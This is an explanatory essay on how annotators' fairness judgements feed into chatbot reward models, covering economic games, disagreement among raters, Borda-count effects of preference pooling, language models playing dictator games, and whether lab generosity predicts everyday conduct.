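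In the 2022 version, Klockmann and colleagues also asked dictators to predict what algorithms trained by other people would choose in three test cases. For each additional selfish choice they predicted, their own share of selfish choices was about 9 percentage points higher. Among those who shared the training with 99 others, the link was weaker and not statistically significant. The researchers suggest that people with almost no influence don't need to believe others are selfish to excuse their own selfish choices. But the dictators made their predictions after their own choices, so some may have assumed others were like them, or used their predictions to justify what they had already done.

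### Punishing and giving

The ultimatum players gave up money to train an AI for strangers, but the Frankfurt dictators didn't become more generous when their algorithm would decide for strangers. These results need not conflict, because the studies made different comparisons. Treiman and colleagues compared people who knew they were training an AI with people who had heard nothing about it, whereas everyone in Frankfurt knew. The share of selfish choices in Frankfurt, usually 70%, might have been higher or lower without an algorithm, and neither study had a group that could show this. Klockmann and colleagues say they were studying people's influence over an algorithm rather than their awareness of training one.

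Players also had to do different things to be fair. Rejecting an offer punishes the proposer, but a dictator who gives up 200 points to help a receiver punishes nobody. A person may be eager to stop others from being unfair but still keep the larger share when she divides the money herself.

The amounts at stake also differed. Rejecting every unfair offer cost an ultimatum player a few cents on average, while participants in the Frankfurt study of later pairs took home about 13 euros, mostly from the divisions. The Frankfurt dictators also had only partial influence over the strangers, because the algorithm for the later pair gave equal weight to the choices of that pair's own dictator. In the companion study, sharing the training equally with one other person made dictators more selfish. Treiman's players heard only that their responses would train an AI, and some may have thought they alone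 were training it.

### Unfair offers from machines

In both of Treiman's experiments, players accepted offers from the AI about as often as offers from people, and the difference was not statistically significant. These results don't support the explanation that players were strict because they disliked getting low offers from a machine.

Most of the earlier studies that Treiman and colleagues cite found that people accept more unfair offers from computers than from other people, although one found the reverse. Treiman and colleagues suggest that their own players did not distinguish between the two because they saw only an anonymous outline on a screen. In one of the earlier studies, an actor sat opposite the player, which may have made unfair offers easier to resent.

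*Lay belief about AI and its decision-making* (2026) found that people think of AI as driven by reason and humans as driven by emotion. Participants in an ultimatum game made more economically rational choices when they believed their competitor was an AI. For a responder, this means accepting more low offers.

Other recent evidence conflicts with this. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* covers five games, including the ultimatum game. In all five, people's decisions reduced payoffs more when their partner was an AI than when it was a human. Some participants faced an AI because a person had chosen to delegate the decision to it, and others because of a random draw. When the decision was delegated, people may have resented the person who delegated it as well as the offer, a reaction that a study without delegation would not capture.

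Contact with an unfair machine may also affect how people treat one another. *Evidence of spillovers from (non)cooperative human-bot to human-human interactions* describes earlier experiments in which people who had faced an unfair algorithm in a dictator game were later less willing to punish an unfair human. Those experiments didn't include a fair or neutral algorithm, so contact with any machine might have had the same effect. Treiman's players, by contrast, stayed strict after the training had ended. One possible reason for the difference is that Treiman's players could reject an unfair offer, whereas the receiver in a dictator game has to accept it.

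Because the results are so mixed, a developer shouldn't assume that people's reactions to an AI's offers show what they would accept from a colleague. If players accept an AI's low offers only because they see no point in punishing a machine, the AI might learn to treat low offers as fair.

### From small bonuses to chatbot ratings

Treiman and colleagues say their findings apply only to situations that resemble the ultimatum game. Rating a chatbot's answers resembles the game in one important way, because paid annotators usually know their choices will train an AI. But an unfair offer would hurt the responder, while Maria isn't on the team whose bonus she is judging. If players rejected low offers mainly out of anger, Maria has less reason to react as they did.

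Maria also gives up no money when she clicks. People who will give up money to teach an AI fairness might be even more willing to do so for free, so the effect on annotation could be larger than in the games. But free answers are also easier to give without meaning them. Maria might choose equal shares because they sound right for a chatbot, even if she wouldn't give up 15 cents for equality.

Maria's influence is closer to that of a Frankfurt dictator who shared the training. If 40 contractors did equal amounts of work, each would supply 2.5% of the data, and much less in larger projects. The dictators used their reduced responsibility to keep more money. Maria earns the same whichever answer she clicks, so she can't be selfish in that way, but she can save herself effort. If she is paid per task and believes that her answer will make little difference among thousands, she has a reason to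 skim. This would probably make her answers careless, though the Frankfurt experiments didn't test this.

The games also don't show which way her answer would move. In the ultimatum game, a stricter player rejects offers far from an even split. With the bonus, someone who wants to teach a chatbot fairness might favour equal shares or insist on rewarding the person who did half the work. So a developer can't correct the data by assuming every annotator leans towards equality.

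The developer could measure the effect by telling a random half of the annotators that their answers will train a chatbot for managers, and the other half that their answers are for an opinion survey. The pay, questions and layout would stay the same, and the chatbot would learn only from the first half's answers, so that nobody was misled. If 65% of the first half and 50% of the second chose equal shares, knowing the purpose would have raised the figure by about 15 percentage points, give or take chance differences between the halves. The developer could then ask people in the first half whether they would give the same advice to a friend who manages a single team. Maria might say no, and explain that a rule for thousands of managers she will never meet should be harder to abuse than advice to one she trusts.

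## What disagreement means and what pooling does to it

Suppose 100 annotators see the question about the bonus. Maria and 54 others choose equal shares, and 45 choose to give half the money to the person who did half the work. The developer has to turn these choices into one score for each answer. Whether the score means anything depends on why the annotators disagreed.

### Mistakes, readings and values

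Some of the 45 may have clicked the wrong answer by accident. Others may have taken "better" to mean easier for the manager to defend to his boss, while Maria picked the answer that seemed fairest to the team. The rest may have read the question as she did and still think that pay should follow work, and only they disagree with her about fairness.

The reward model can't tell these groups apart, because it receives only 55 clicks one way and 45 the other. The standard training method assumes the differences are random noise. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) challenge that assumption in *Diverging Preferences*. They sorted the sources of disagreement in preference datasets into ten categories and found that most disagreements came from things like underspecified tasks and response style. A task is underspecified if annotators have to fill in something important, such as what the other three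 people on the team were doing.

People can also read a word differently without noticing. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale describe an international study, the Global AI Dialogues, in which participants broadly agreed that AI in education should be accessible. Nigerian participants took "accessible" to mean good output, while Japanese and German participants took it to mean teaching adapted to the student. Some conflicts in Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale's own data look more like differences in values, such as whether chatbots should behave like humans. Many people also distinguished between what an AI should do by default and on request, so two people who seem to disagree may only be thinking of different situations.

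A developer can separate the three causes by asking the same people again, starting with the same question, unchanged, a few weeks later. If all 100 annotators were alike, each with a 55% chance of clicking on equal shares, about 25 of the 45 would switch to equal shares the second time. If they hold settled views, nearly all of the 45 will give the same answer again. Repeating the question won't catch someone who misreads the amounts the same way twice, so the developer should also spell out what each person chose ("$5,000 for one person and $1,667 for each of the others") and ask if she meant it.

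The developer could next remove the room for interpretation by asking a random half of the annotators which division is fairer to the four people on the team, and adding that nobody was busy with other work. The other half would see the old question. If 45% of those who see the old question but only 20% of those who see the new one choose shares by output, much of the original disagreement came from different readings of the question.

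| Cause | Same question again | Question made more precise | What the developer can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Many people switch | Little change, unless the old wording caused the errors | Collect more answers |
| Different readings | People repeat their answers | Disagreement shrinks | Rewrite the question |
| Different values | People repeat their answers | Disagreement remains | Decide how to treat both views |

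Some people who switch answers may be torn or have no opinion, rather than have made a mistake. People may also answer differently because one uses "fair" to mean "equal" and another uses it to mean "deserved". The developer can check for this by asking instead how much the manager ought to pay each person. If people still name different amounts, they disagree about more than the meaning of "fair".

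### Differences between groups and within them

According to *DICES Dataset* (Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), most annotation projects collect only three to five ratings per conversation. That is too few to show how divided people are. If 60% of the public would call a conversation safe, a majority of a randomly chosen panel of five would still call it unsafe about 32% of the time.

Aroyo and colleagues recruited 123 people in the United States, aiming for similar numbers in each combination of age group and ethnicity. Each person rated the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot into an unsafe reply. The researchers removed 19 people for poor work, such as finishing suspiciously fast or giving every conversation the same label. A majority vote among the remaining 104 would miss a view held by 60% of the population only 1 or 2% of the time.

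They also measured how much people agreed with others of their own ethnicity. Latine raters agreed most on a measure of inter-rater reliability, but White raters agreed most when the researchers counted how many people gave the most popular answer, so a developer should be careful about calling one group more united than another. The questions about "unfair bias" asked whether a conversation incited hatred against a person or group, which has little to do with everyday fairness questions such as how to divide a bonus.

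HUMAINE was a later and much larger study of which chatbots people prefer. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, recruited 23,404 people in the United States and Britain through Prolific, the company they work for. Each participant chose a topic and sent every message to two unnamed AI models at once. After at least three exchanges, the participant picked the better model or called a tie, once overall and once for each of four qualities.

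The researchers used stratified recruitment, which means they recruited separately from 22 groups defined by country and by age, ethnicity or politics. This gave them enough people from small groups but overrepresented those groups in the sample, so they weighted the results to match census data. Weighting can change whether a view has majority support. Suppose a sample is half younger and half older people, and 60% of the younger and 45% of the older favour equal shares. In the whole sample, 52.5% favour equal shares. If only 30% of the public is in the younger group, the weighted figure is 49.5%.

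Age made the most difference in HUMAINE. Among the 28 models, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average. The figure was 1.5 places for politics and 1.3 for ethnicity. One model from the French company Mistral came first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those aged 55 and over. In Britain it came second in the younger group and tenth in the older one.

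These shifts can look larger than the differences in opinion behind them. Many of the lower-ranked models were statistically indistinguishable, so a small change in their scores could move them several places. Petrova and colleagues don't report how much of the variation between individuals the groups account for, and that share could be small even when group averages clearly differ. In the example above, two people from different age groups would disagree about equal shares 51% of the time, compared with 48% for two younger people and 49.5% for two older people. Age accounts for only about 2% of the variation in answers, so knowing Maria's age would barely help a developer predict her click.

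Combining categories may help somewhat, because a person's age, ethnicity and politics don't always have separate effects. Petrova and colleagues tested this using how often people called a tie. In Britain, the separate effects of politics and ethnicity could not explain about half of the variation between combinations of the two. But some combinations had very few observations, with only 26 from Black supporters of Reform UK, so part of that result may be chance.

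HUMAINE reports little about fairness itself. The closest quality it measured was "Trust, Ethics & Safety", on which participants called a tie 65% of the time, compared with 10% when choosing an overall winner. Petrova and colleagues suggest that the models may be similarly safe, or that ordinary conversations rarely bring up ethics. In their pilot study, one rating item combined fairness with honesty and empathy.

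### How the majority's choice can lose

Now suppose the developer has ruled out mistakes and different readings, and adds a third answer that divides the bonus by need. Every annotator ranks the three answers:

- **55 people:** equal shares, then output, then need
- **45 people:** output, then need, then equal shares

Equal shares beat output by 55 to 45 and beat need by the same margin. If the developer held a vote on each pair, equal shares would win both of theirs. But the developer could also add up each answer's win rates against its two rivals:

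| Division | Against equal | Against output | Against need | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | – | 0.55 | 0.55 | 1.10 |
| By output | 0.45 | – | 1.00 | 1.45 |
| By need | 0.45 | 0.00 | – | 0.45 |

By this count output wins easily, although most people think equal shares are better. Output wins only because the list includes need, which nobody ranks first and everyone ranks below output. Without need on the list, equal shares would win by 0.55 to 0.45. So the developer can change which division comes out as fairest by adding an answer that nobody would choose.

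This kind of count is called a Borda count, after a voting rule that gives candidates points for their place in each voter's ranking. In its favour, output may be the better compromise, since nobody ranks it last and 45 people rank equal shares last. But that depends on how strongly people feel, which neither rankings nor clicks record.

Pairwise voting can leave no division that beats both of the others. If the annotators fell into three equal camps with suitable rankings, equal shares could beat dividing by output, dividing by output could beat dividing by need, and dividing by need could beat equal shares, each by two to one. A developer has to choose a rule for combining answers, and the annotators' clicks alone don't determine which one.

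### What the reward model learns

Developers who train a reward model may not realise that they have chosen a rule for combining judgements. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves that the standard method ranks options by Borda count when it leaves out information that affects people's choices, which the paper calls hidden context. In the example, the hidden context is which of the two camps each annotator belongs to.

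Training with the standard formula adjusts the scores until each option's predicted wins, added up over all its rivals, match its actual wins. For the 100 annotators, this gives output a score about 0.53 points above equal shares, and need a score about 0.99 points below equal shares. The predictions for individual pairs are then well off:

| Pair | People who chose the first | Reward model's prediction |
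|---|---|---|
| Equal shares or output | 55% | 37% |
| Equal shares or need | 55% | 73% |
| Output or need | 100% | 82% |

The totals are still right, since equal shares win 110 points in both columns (55 + 55 and 37 + 73). The individual predictions are wrong because each division gets only one score. Output beats need by a wide margin and equal shares beat need narrowly, so the model gives output a higher score than equal shares. That would be reasonable for one group of people with similar views, but the data here combine two groups who disagree.

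The proof assumes that annotators see every pair equally often, that the developer has unlimited data, and that the model can give each option any score. Real training only approximates these conditions. Annotators compare whatever answers the chatbot writes, and if those answers seldom included division by need, equal shares might score higher after all.

Random mistakes do much less harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that if the hidden differences behave like independent noise of the same kind for every option, the method correctly ranks the options by how much people value them on average. It can fail when the differences are systematic, as differences in values usually are.

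Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises students applying to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. Suppose the information leaves 80% of users one point worse off each, because it wastes their time, and the other 20% better off by 20 points each. The average user gains 3.2 points, but only 20% of comparisons favor including the information, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the average benefit from comparisons alone. They also warn against simply following whoever feels most strongly, since people with extreme preferences may want something dangerous.

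The Borda count also gives annotators a reason to misreport their views. If the 55 people in the bonus example pretended to rank need above output, output's total would fall from 1.45 to 0.90, need's would rise to 1.00, and equal shares would win with 1.10. Paid annotators probably wouldn't do this, because they don't know how others will answer and have little to gain, but an organised group of users who rate a chatbot's answers might.

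Pooling answers to different questions also causes problems. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons, one on its harmfulness comparisons, and a third on both, then tested them on jailbreaks, which are requests written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. The helpfulness model scored the harmful answer higher in 52.4% of cases and the harmlessness model in 3.7%. The combined model did so in 25.1%, because its training data didn't identify which question each annotator had been answering.

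### Language models as dictators

If training reduces a divided public's judgements to one ranking, AI models might give the same answer almost every time on questions where people disagree. Some evidence from the dictator game supports this.

Manning and Horton (2026), in *General Social Agents*, gave OpenAI's GPT-4o six dictator games from a 2002 study by Gary Charness and Matthew Rabin. In each game, the dictator chooses between two divisions, "Left" and "Right". In one game, Left gives the dictator 600 and the other player 400, while Right gives the dictator 300 and the other player 700. People split fairly evenly between the options in five of the six games. In the sixth, where Left was worse for both players, they all chose Right.

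GPT-4o played each game 1,000 times without special instructions and strongly favoured Right in nearly all of them. Its share of Left choices differed from the human share by 0.42 on average, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is the largest possible error. Manning and Horton also had 494 people play eight new three-player games, and people again split fairly evenly in most of them. GPT-4o mostly chose Option B, with an average error of 0.259.

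GPT-4o's default answers did not show the variety found among people, but it could produce some of that variety when prompted. Manning and Horton wrote descriptions of three characters who cared to different degrees about their own money, equality and the total payout, and tuned the descriptions to fit the human results. This reduced the error from 0.42 to 0.20 in the original games and from 0.259 to 0.206 in the new ones.

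In *Benevolent Dictators?*, Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2025) let eight models decide how much of a sum, usually $10, to keep and how much to give away. They wrote the instructions in ten neutral ways and ran each version ten times. Most of the models centred on an even split, while people give away about 28% on average. When models departed from this, they tended to give away more than half. The main exception was a small Qwen model, which kept the larger share more often than the others.

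Claude and DeepSeek rarely departed from an even split, but Google's Gemini gave different answers when the wording changed slightly. It gave away far more when the money was called "BTC" than when it was called "Bitcoin". It also gave away a larger share when there was more money to divide, whereas people tend to give a smaller share. Longer system prompts, the standing instructions a company gives its model, made several models more generous. All eight models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may behave differently.

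Training on preference data could produce this kind of bunching even if annotators were almost evenly divided. Suppose that they see only equal shares and output, and 55% choose equal shares. The gap between the two scores is then only 0.2 points. But the last stage of training pushes the chatbot towards high scores, and in the ideal case it changes the odds as follows:

new odds = old odds × exp(score gap / β)

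β sets the strength of the penalty that keeps the chatbot close to its earlier version. If β is 0.05, the odds of recommending equal shares rise about 55-fold. A chatbot that used to recommend each division half the time would now recommend equal shares about 98% of the time. Someone who saw only the finished chatbot might wrongly conclude that nearly all the annotators favoured equality.

However, neither study shows that preference data caused the bunching. Researchers would need to test the same model before and after training on that data to show this. The model may have learned to favor even splits from its initial training text, or from example answers that developers wrote. A model also can't spend the money it keeps, and Einwiller and colleagues suggest that it may have no self-interest, or may treat fairness as the safe answer. They say that the causes are hard to separate.

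GPT-4o may have chosen Right and Option B because both were listed second, rather than because of a view about money. Researchers could check this by swapping the order of the options.

### Ways to keep the disagreement

One remedy is to have the reward model give each answer a range of possible scores instead of just one. Siththaranjan and colleagues call this distributional preference learning. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects how people judge the answer. The developer can then look into the cause, or make the system cautious by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range.

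They tested this on the combined helpfulness and harmlessness data. The method detected that something was missing, although it had no information that annotators had answered two different questions. In one version, the answers explained 53% of the variation in scores for the combined data, compared with 89% for helpfulness alone and 77% for harmlessness alone. With cautious scoring, the best version gave the harmful answer to a jailbreak the higher score in 13.4% of cases, compared with 25.1% for the ordinary reward model, but it was about two percentage points less accurate at judging helpfulness. The improvement came from the caution, since the same version gave the harmful answer the higher score in 32.1% of cases without it.

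Caution makes sense when low scores indicate possible harm, but it is harder to justify when dividing a bonus. Scoring each division by the views of the people who like it least would favour output, because nobody ranks it last. The 55 people who prefer equal shares would lose again, this time because a minority can block an option it dislikes. The range also doesn't show whether annotators made mistakes, read the question differently or held different values. And the method treats the ranges for two answers as independent, so it doesn't record that the same people rank equal shares last and output first.

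Developers could instead train separate models for different groups. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale cite work in which researchers trained a model on data from particular Reddit communities, and members of those communities preferred the results. HUMAINE's findings on age also suggest that one ranking of chatbots won't suit everyone. But people of the same age group or ethnicity still disagree a lot. In the earlier example, 60% of younger and 45% of older people favour equal shares, and 30% of the public is younger. If a single model recommended shares based on output, 49.5% of people would disagree with it. If separate models recommended equal shares to younger people and shares based on output to older people, 43.5% would still disagree with the model for their group.

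A more basic objection is that when people disagree about fairness, separate models would preserve both views but leave them without a shared rule. A chatbot can write formally for one person and casually for another without causing conflict, but a team has only one bonus to divide. If the manager's chatbot recommends dividing it by output and his employee's recommends equal shares, each will arrive at the meeting with advice that confirms what they already thought.

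A single chatbot could also explain both views, say roughly what share of people hold each, and ask the manager what the team had agreed. That would keep more of the disagreement than a single recommendation, though the developer would still have to decide which views to include. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale argue that there are limits to how pluralistic one model can be, and that companies have not yet applied pluralistic methods to widely available models.

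Annotators could also discuss the question before they vote. If Zhang and colleagues are right that many disagreements come from unclear tasks, discussion might remove some of them, because people would notice that they had been answering different questions. It could also bring out facts some had missed. But the two camps might still disagree, and if people did change their votes, it could be because of a good argument or one confident speaker. Discussion would also change what the data measure, since most people judge a colleague's bonus without first discussing it with a group.

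A developer who has people discuss their fairness judgements should record each person's private vote before and after the discussion. The developer should also have a similar group vote twice without a discussion, to see how many people change their vote anyway. If many more people change their vote after the discussion, the developer should keep both the before and after votes, because the earlier votes are the better guide to what people think in ordinary life.

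## Whether fairness in answers and games predicts everyday conduct

Even if a developer knew exactly what annotators think is fair, the annotators might not act on it. Maria chooses equal shares when she annotates, but she kept $4,000 when she divided a $10,000 bonus among her own team of four. An equal split would have cost her $1,500, while choosing equal shares as an annotator cost her nothing. She also annotated alone, but she divided the bonus among people she saw every day.

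Researchers usually study these two differences separately. Some compare what people say they would do with what people do when the consequences are real. Others compare how people divide real money in a laboratory with how they, or people like them, behave outside it.

### Imagined and real choices

In *What we say and what we do* (2012), FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues gave 20 people in Cambridge £20 each and told them that a volunteer in another room was about to get 20 painful electric shocks. Before each shock, participants could pay up to £1 to weaken it, and paying the full £1 cancelled it. At the end, a random draw would multiply their remaining money by anything from one to ten. If every multiple was equally likely, each pound spent cost them about £5.50 in expected winnings. The participants had met the volunteer and felt a mild shock themselves, and after each choice they watched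 a video of the volunteer's hand. They didn't know that the volunteer was working with the researchers or that the videos were old recordings.

Another 26 people only read a description of the situation and said what they would do. On average, they said they would keep £1.53 of the £20, while the people who faced the real choice kept £12.52. Everyone who faced the real choice kept some of the money, but only 7% of those who imagined it said they would. Yet when the researchers described the task to 88 others, 74% expected people to keep less money if the choice was real.

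Some of the gap may come from the form of the question. People in the real task made 20 separate decisions and could compromise on each one. The written version asked whether they would spend their £20 to stop the shocks or keep it. The average and spread of the answers fit a split in which two of the 26 people said they would keep all £20 and the other 24 said they would keep nothing. Some of the 24 might have said they would keep a few pounds if the question had mentioned that option, though probably not enough to close a gap of £11.

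Some participants may also have suspected that the shocks were fake and so seen no harm in keeping the money. FeldmanHall and colleagues excluded four people with serious doubts, and the 15 who doubted least still kept £11.75 on average.

In a second study, the more detail the researchers gave people about the imagined situation, the closer their answers came to what people did in the real one. If the same is true of fairness, a developer who wants answers that better match what people do could describe the bonus case more fully, including who the three colleagues are and what the person answering would gain or lose.

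However, people don't always act more selfishly than they say they would. In 2018 the psychologist Dries Bostyn and two colleagues adapted the trolley problem, in which a person can save several people by harming one. Participants saw a cage with five mice and a cage with one, and heard that the five would get a painful shock unless the participant pressed a button to send it to the one. (No mouse actually got a shock.) Of those who faced the cages, 84% pressed the button, compared with 66% of a separate group who only imagined the situation. Nobody could make money from the choice, so selfishness doesn't explain the difference. Participants' earlier answers to a set of written trolley problems did not predict who would press the button.

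People's judgements may change when a situation becomes real. In *The outlandish, the realistic, and the real*, people judged whether someone in a small game show should press a button. When the researchers staged the show, people were more likely to say that a player should press it than that an audience member should. When people only read about the show, they were more likely to say that the audience member should. The paper suggests that people calmly reading about a dilemma are in a different emotional state from people facing one, and may not realise how much this affects their judgement.

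If that is right, Maria might sincerely think both that equal shares are fair when she reads the manager's question and that she deserves more after months of leading her own team. Her conduct would then match what she thought was fair when she acted, but not the answer she clicked earlier.

### The card dealers

Games with real money show what people do, not just what they say they would do, since a dictator who gives away $2 has $2 less. But he may not be as generous at work. Levitt and List (2007) give several reasons for doubt. Players know that researchers are watching and may be able to tell who chose what. The games leave out the context of everyday decisions, such as a shared history, and the sums are usually small. People who volunteer for experiments may differ from those who make such decisions in everyday life. Players also have few options and little time, whereas a manager who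 gives someone less this year can make up for it next year.

Levitt and List model utility as moral satisfaction plus wealth (U = M + W). Being watched reduces the moral satisfaction of keeping money, and a larger sum increases the financial gain. People should therefore be more generous in a laboratory, where they are watched and the sums are small, than when they divide a large sum unobserved. How managers divide bonuses is harder to predict, because their teams may watch them more closely than a researcher would and remember the decision for years.

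In a study published in 2006, List had sports card dealers sell to buyers who offered either a low price or a high one. In the laboratory, dealers who were offered more chose to supply a better card, which looks like fairness, since they could have kept the money and supplied a poor one. List then sent buyers to dealers at a card show who didn't know they were in an experiment, and had the cards professionally graded. Dealers from out of town gave little extra quality for the higher price. Local dealers gave more, presumably because they hoped to see the buyer again. This suggests that dealers in the market who supplied better cards for more money did so mostly to protect their reputation, rather than out of fairness.

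In a reply to Levitt and List, the economist Colin Camerer reanalysed List's data and argued that the evidence for a difference between the laboratory and the market was weaker than they had suggested. The difference depends heavily on the out-of-town dealers, who were only part of the sample. List and Omar Al-Ubaydli later disputed the reanalysis. Camerer also argued that laboratory results tend to match behaviour in the field when the laboratory task closely resembles the field situation.

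Even if List is right about the dealers, it doesn't follow that fairness at work is only for show. Most managers are more like the local dealers, since they will see the same people tomorrow. A concern for reputation may well lead them to divide a bonus fairly. But a game between anonymous strangers wouldn't measure that concern, so its results could overstate or understate how fairly managers behave at work.

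### Seven games and five requests

Another approach is to observe the same people outside the laboratory. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez (2019) report such an experiment and review earlier ones in *On the external validity of social preference games*. The 2015 working-paper version, *On the External Validity of Social-Preference Games*, describes the procedure in detail.

The researchers recruited 363 people, mostly current and former University of London students, who agreed to visit a laboratory on three days in one week. On the first day, participants rated how often they had done each of 20 good deeds, such as giving money to charity or carrying a stranger's belongings. On the second, they played seven games, once each, and the researchers paid out one game chosen at random. The seven consisted of two rounds each of the dictator, ultimatum and trust games, and one public good game:

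| Game | How it works | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Dictator | One player divides £10 | 37% gave nothing; 25% gave half |
| Ultimatum | One player offers a split of £10; the other accepts or rejects it | 37% offered half; 14% of responders rejected the offer |
| Trust | One player sends any part of £10, which the researchers triple; the other decides how much to send back | The most common amount sent was £2; 47% of receivers sent nothing back |
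| Public good | Four players each put any part of £10 into a fund, which the researchers double and share equally | 21% put in nothing; 21% put in everything |

On the third day, participants did an unrelated task about consumer products and collected £30 in notes and coins, so that everyone had change. As they left, a research assistant asked each of them for one of five things:

| Request | People asked | Response |
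|---|---|---|
| Help to carry two large, light boxes | 50 | 88% helped |
| Use of their phone for a quick call | 44 | 70% lent it |
| Money for a children's charity | 59 | 58% gave |
| Money for an environmental charity | 73 | 33% gave |
| Money for the laboratory's research | 48 | 50% gave |

The games hardly predicted who would help or give. LSE's *Learning about pro social behaviours out of the lab* reports that only one of 40 correlations between a game decision and a response to a request was statistically significant, and none was after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. About two of 40 would be significant by chance. In the working paper, the one significant result was a correlation of 0.54 between the amount people sent in the trust game and their gift to the children's charity. The games were slightly better at predicting answers to the list of good deeds. Three of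 the eight game decisions were significantly related to it, though no correlation was above 0.2.

Each request involved only about 50 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a weak relationship. With 50 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.28 to be significant, and the experiment would detect a true correlation of 0.14 only about one time in six. Only six people refused to carry the boxes, which is too few to tell much about who refuses. Combining the three requests for money gives a better test, with 180 people. None of the eight game decisions was significantly related to these donations, but even this test would detect a correlation of 0.14 only about half the time at best.

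Carelessness in the games may also have hidden a relationship with everyday conduct. In one round of the ultimatum game, every participant was offered £5 out of £10, and roughly 14% rejected it. Few people would call an even split unfair, so some of those who rejected it had probably misunderstood the game or weren't paying attention. But participants weren't all choosing at random, because about two thirds of the correlations between the game decisions were significant. People who were generous in one game tended to be generous in others, at least within the same session.

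The review of earlier research found a somewhat stronger relationship. Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023), in *Bridging the gap between the economics lab and the field*, report that 39.7% of the correlations in the review were statistically significant and that the average correlation was 0.14. LSE's summary puts the significant share at about one third. Either share is much higher than chance would produce. However, Galizzi and Navarro-Martinez warn that journals prefer positive results, and that researchers can easily dismiss a negative one by saying that the game was never meant to predict that behaviour. The true average could therefore be lower.

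A correlation of 0.14 means that choices in the game account for about 2% of the variation in the behaviour outside it. Someone who gives more than the typical player has about a 54% chance of also doing more than the typical person outside the game, compared with 50% if the two were unrelated.

### Generosity is not the same as fairness

None of the five requests involved dividing something that people had earned together. Most people would not consider it unfair to walk past a charity collector, and someone who does so may still insist on splitting every restaurant bill exactly. The experiment therefore tests whether games predict prosocial behaviour, and does not show that people ignore their own fairness norms.

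Researchers who use the games often have fairness among acquaintances in mind. *Searching for the external validity of social preference games* (Navarro-Martinez and Pirla, 2025) reviews 52 papers from leading economics journals that used such games without any real-life context, and finds that 34 linked the games to settings outside the laboratory. Of those 34, 11 mentioned social and household interactions, the largest category, while seven mentioned charity and six mentioned relations at work. One paper connected the dictator game to friends who split a restaurant bill equally.

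Navarro-Martinez and Pirla also used an AI model to go through more journals, and surveyed economists who run experiments. All three methods produced similar lists of settings. Navarro-Martinez and Pirla hope the list will make it harder for researchers to decide after the fact which behaviour a game should have predicted. The entries on couples, colleagues and shared bills are closer to the questions users ask a chatbot than the entries on charity are.

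### Making the game more like life

Researchers can test Camerer's point about resemblance by changing a game one step at a time. Wang and Navarro-Martinez did this with 440 people from a university in Barcelona. Most participants first played one or two versions of the dictator game. A few days later, after a second session, participants walked through a campus square where a woman with a bucket asked them to give to a charity. A few weeks later, they got an email about volunteering opportunities, and the researchers recorded which links they clicked.

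In the standard game, participants divided €5 between themselves and another participant. In the second version, they could give the €5 to a charity. In the third, they first earned the €5 by typing sequences of characters. In the fourth, they earned the money, collected it in coins and met a woman with a donation bucket at the laboratory door.

| Version of the game | Correlation with gifts in the square | Correlation with interest in volunteering |
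|---|---|---|
| Another participant receives the money | 0.21 | 0.16 |
| A charity receives it | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| A charity receives money the player has earned | 0.58 | −0.04 |
| The same, but a collector asks in person | 0.65 | 0.03 |

Earning the money made the biggest difference. When the €5 was a windfall, 15% of people gave the charity nothing, and the average gift was €2.24. When people had worked for it, 47% gave nothing and the average fell to €1.34, which was much closer to what people did in the square. In the windfall version, people who later gave nothing in the square had given €1.96 on average, which is another reason not to rely on windfall games to predict how people divide a bonus.

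The fourth game was almost the same event as the one it predicted, except that the charity and the doorway were different. The high correlation may mean only that people who give to one collector tend to give to another. Some people may also have remembered their first gift and tried to match it. The researchers checked whether playing a game affected later giving by including groups who had played none, and found that those groups gave similar amounts in the square. But this check compares only overall amounts. If some participants gave more to match an earlier gift and others gave less, the average could stay the same while the correlation rose.

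Making the games resemble a particular behaviour also improved predictions of that behaviour only. The third and fourth games were no better than the standard game at predicting interest in volunteering, and probably worse. Gifts in the square had almost no relationship with interest in volunteering (a correlation of 0.02 among 366 people). A developer who found a task that predicted how people divide bonuses would therefore need to test it again before using it to predict how they share rent.

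Standard questionnaires about personality and empathy did no better, as none of the nine scores had a correlation stronger than 0.15 with either behaviour. A fairness question for annotators is more like a questionnaire than an encounter with a charity collector. The result gives no reason to expect annotators' answers to predict conduct much better, though it doesn't show that they would do equally poorly, because the questionnaires didn't ask about charity or fairness.

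### Correcting for measurement error

A weak correlation can also come from poor measurement. Maria may be generous in general but refuse a charity collector because she is late for a train, then give nothing in a game because she misread the instructions. One request and one game would be a poor measure of her generosity, even if generosity in games and in everyday life were closely connected.

Statisticians describe this with reliability, the share of the variation in a measure that reflects lasting differences between people and not chance. If the errors in the two measures are independent, then:

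observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the game × reliability of the conduct measure)

If the reliability were 0.5 for a single game and 0.2 for a single everyday act, an observed correlation of 0.14 would be compatible with a true correlation of about 0.44 (0.14 divided by about 0.32, the square root of 0.5 × 0.2). With reliabilities of 0.8 and 0.5, the true correlation would be only about 0.22. These reliabilities are illustrative, not measured. The correction depends so much on them that it can't settle the question unless researchers also measure them.

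Researchers can reduce measurement error by measuring people more often. In *Increasing the external validity of social preference games by reducing measurement error*, Wang and Navarro-Martinez (2023) had the same people play three games on seven occasions, and tracked their prosocial behaviour for 14 days by having them reconstruct each day. The games correlated weakly with single acts, but predicted behaviour much better as the researchers combined more games and more acts.

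The illustrative reliabilities show why this should happen. Averaging seven rounds of the game would raise its reliability from 0.5 to about 0.88, and averaging 14 days of conduct, with one act a day, would raise that measure's reliability from 0.2 to about 0.78. A true correlation of 0.44 would then be measured as about 0.37 instead of 0.14.

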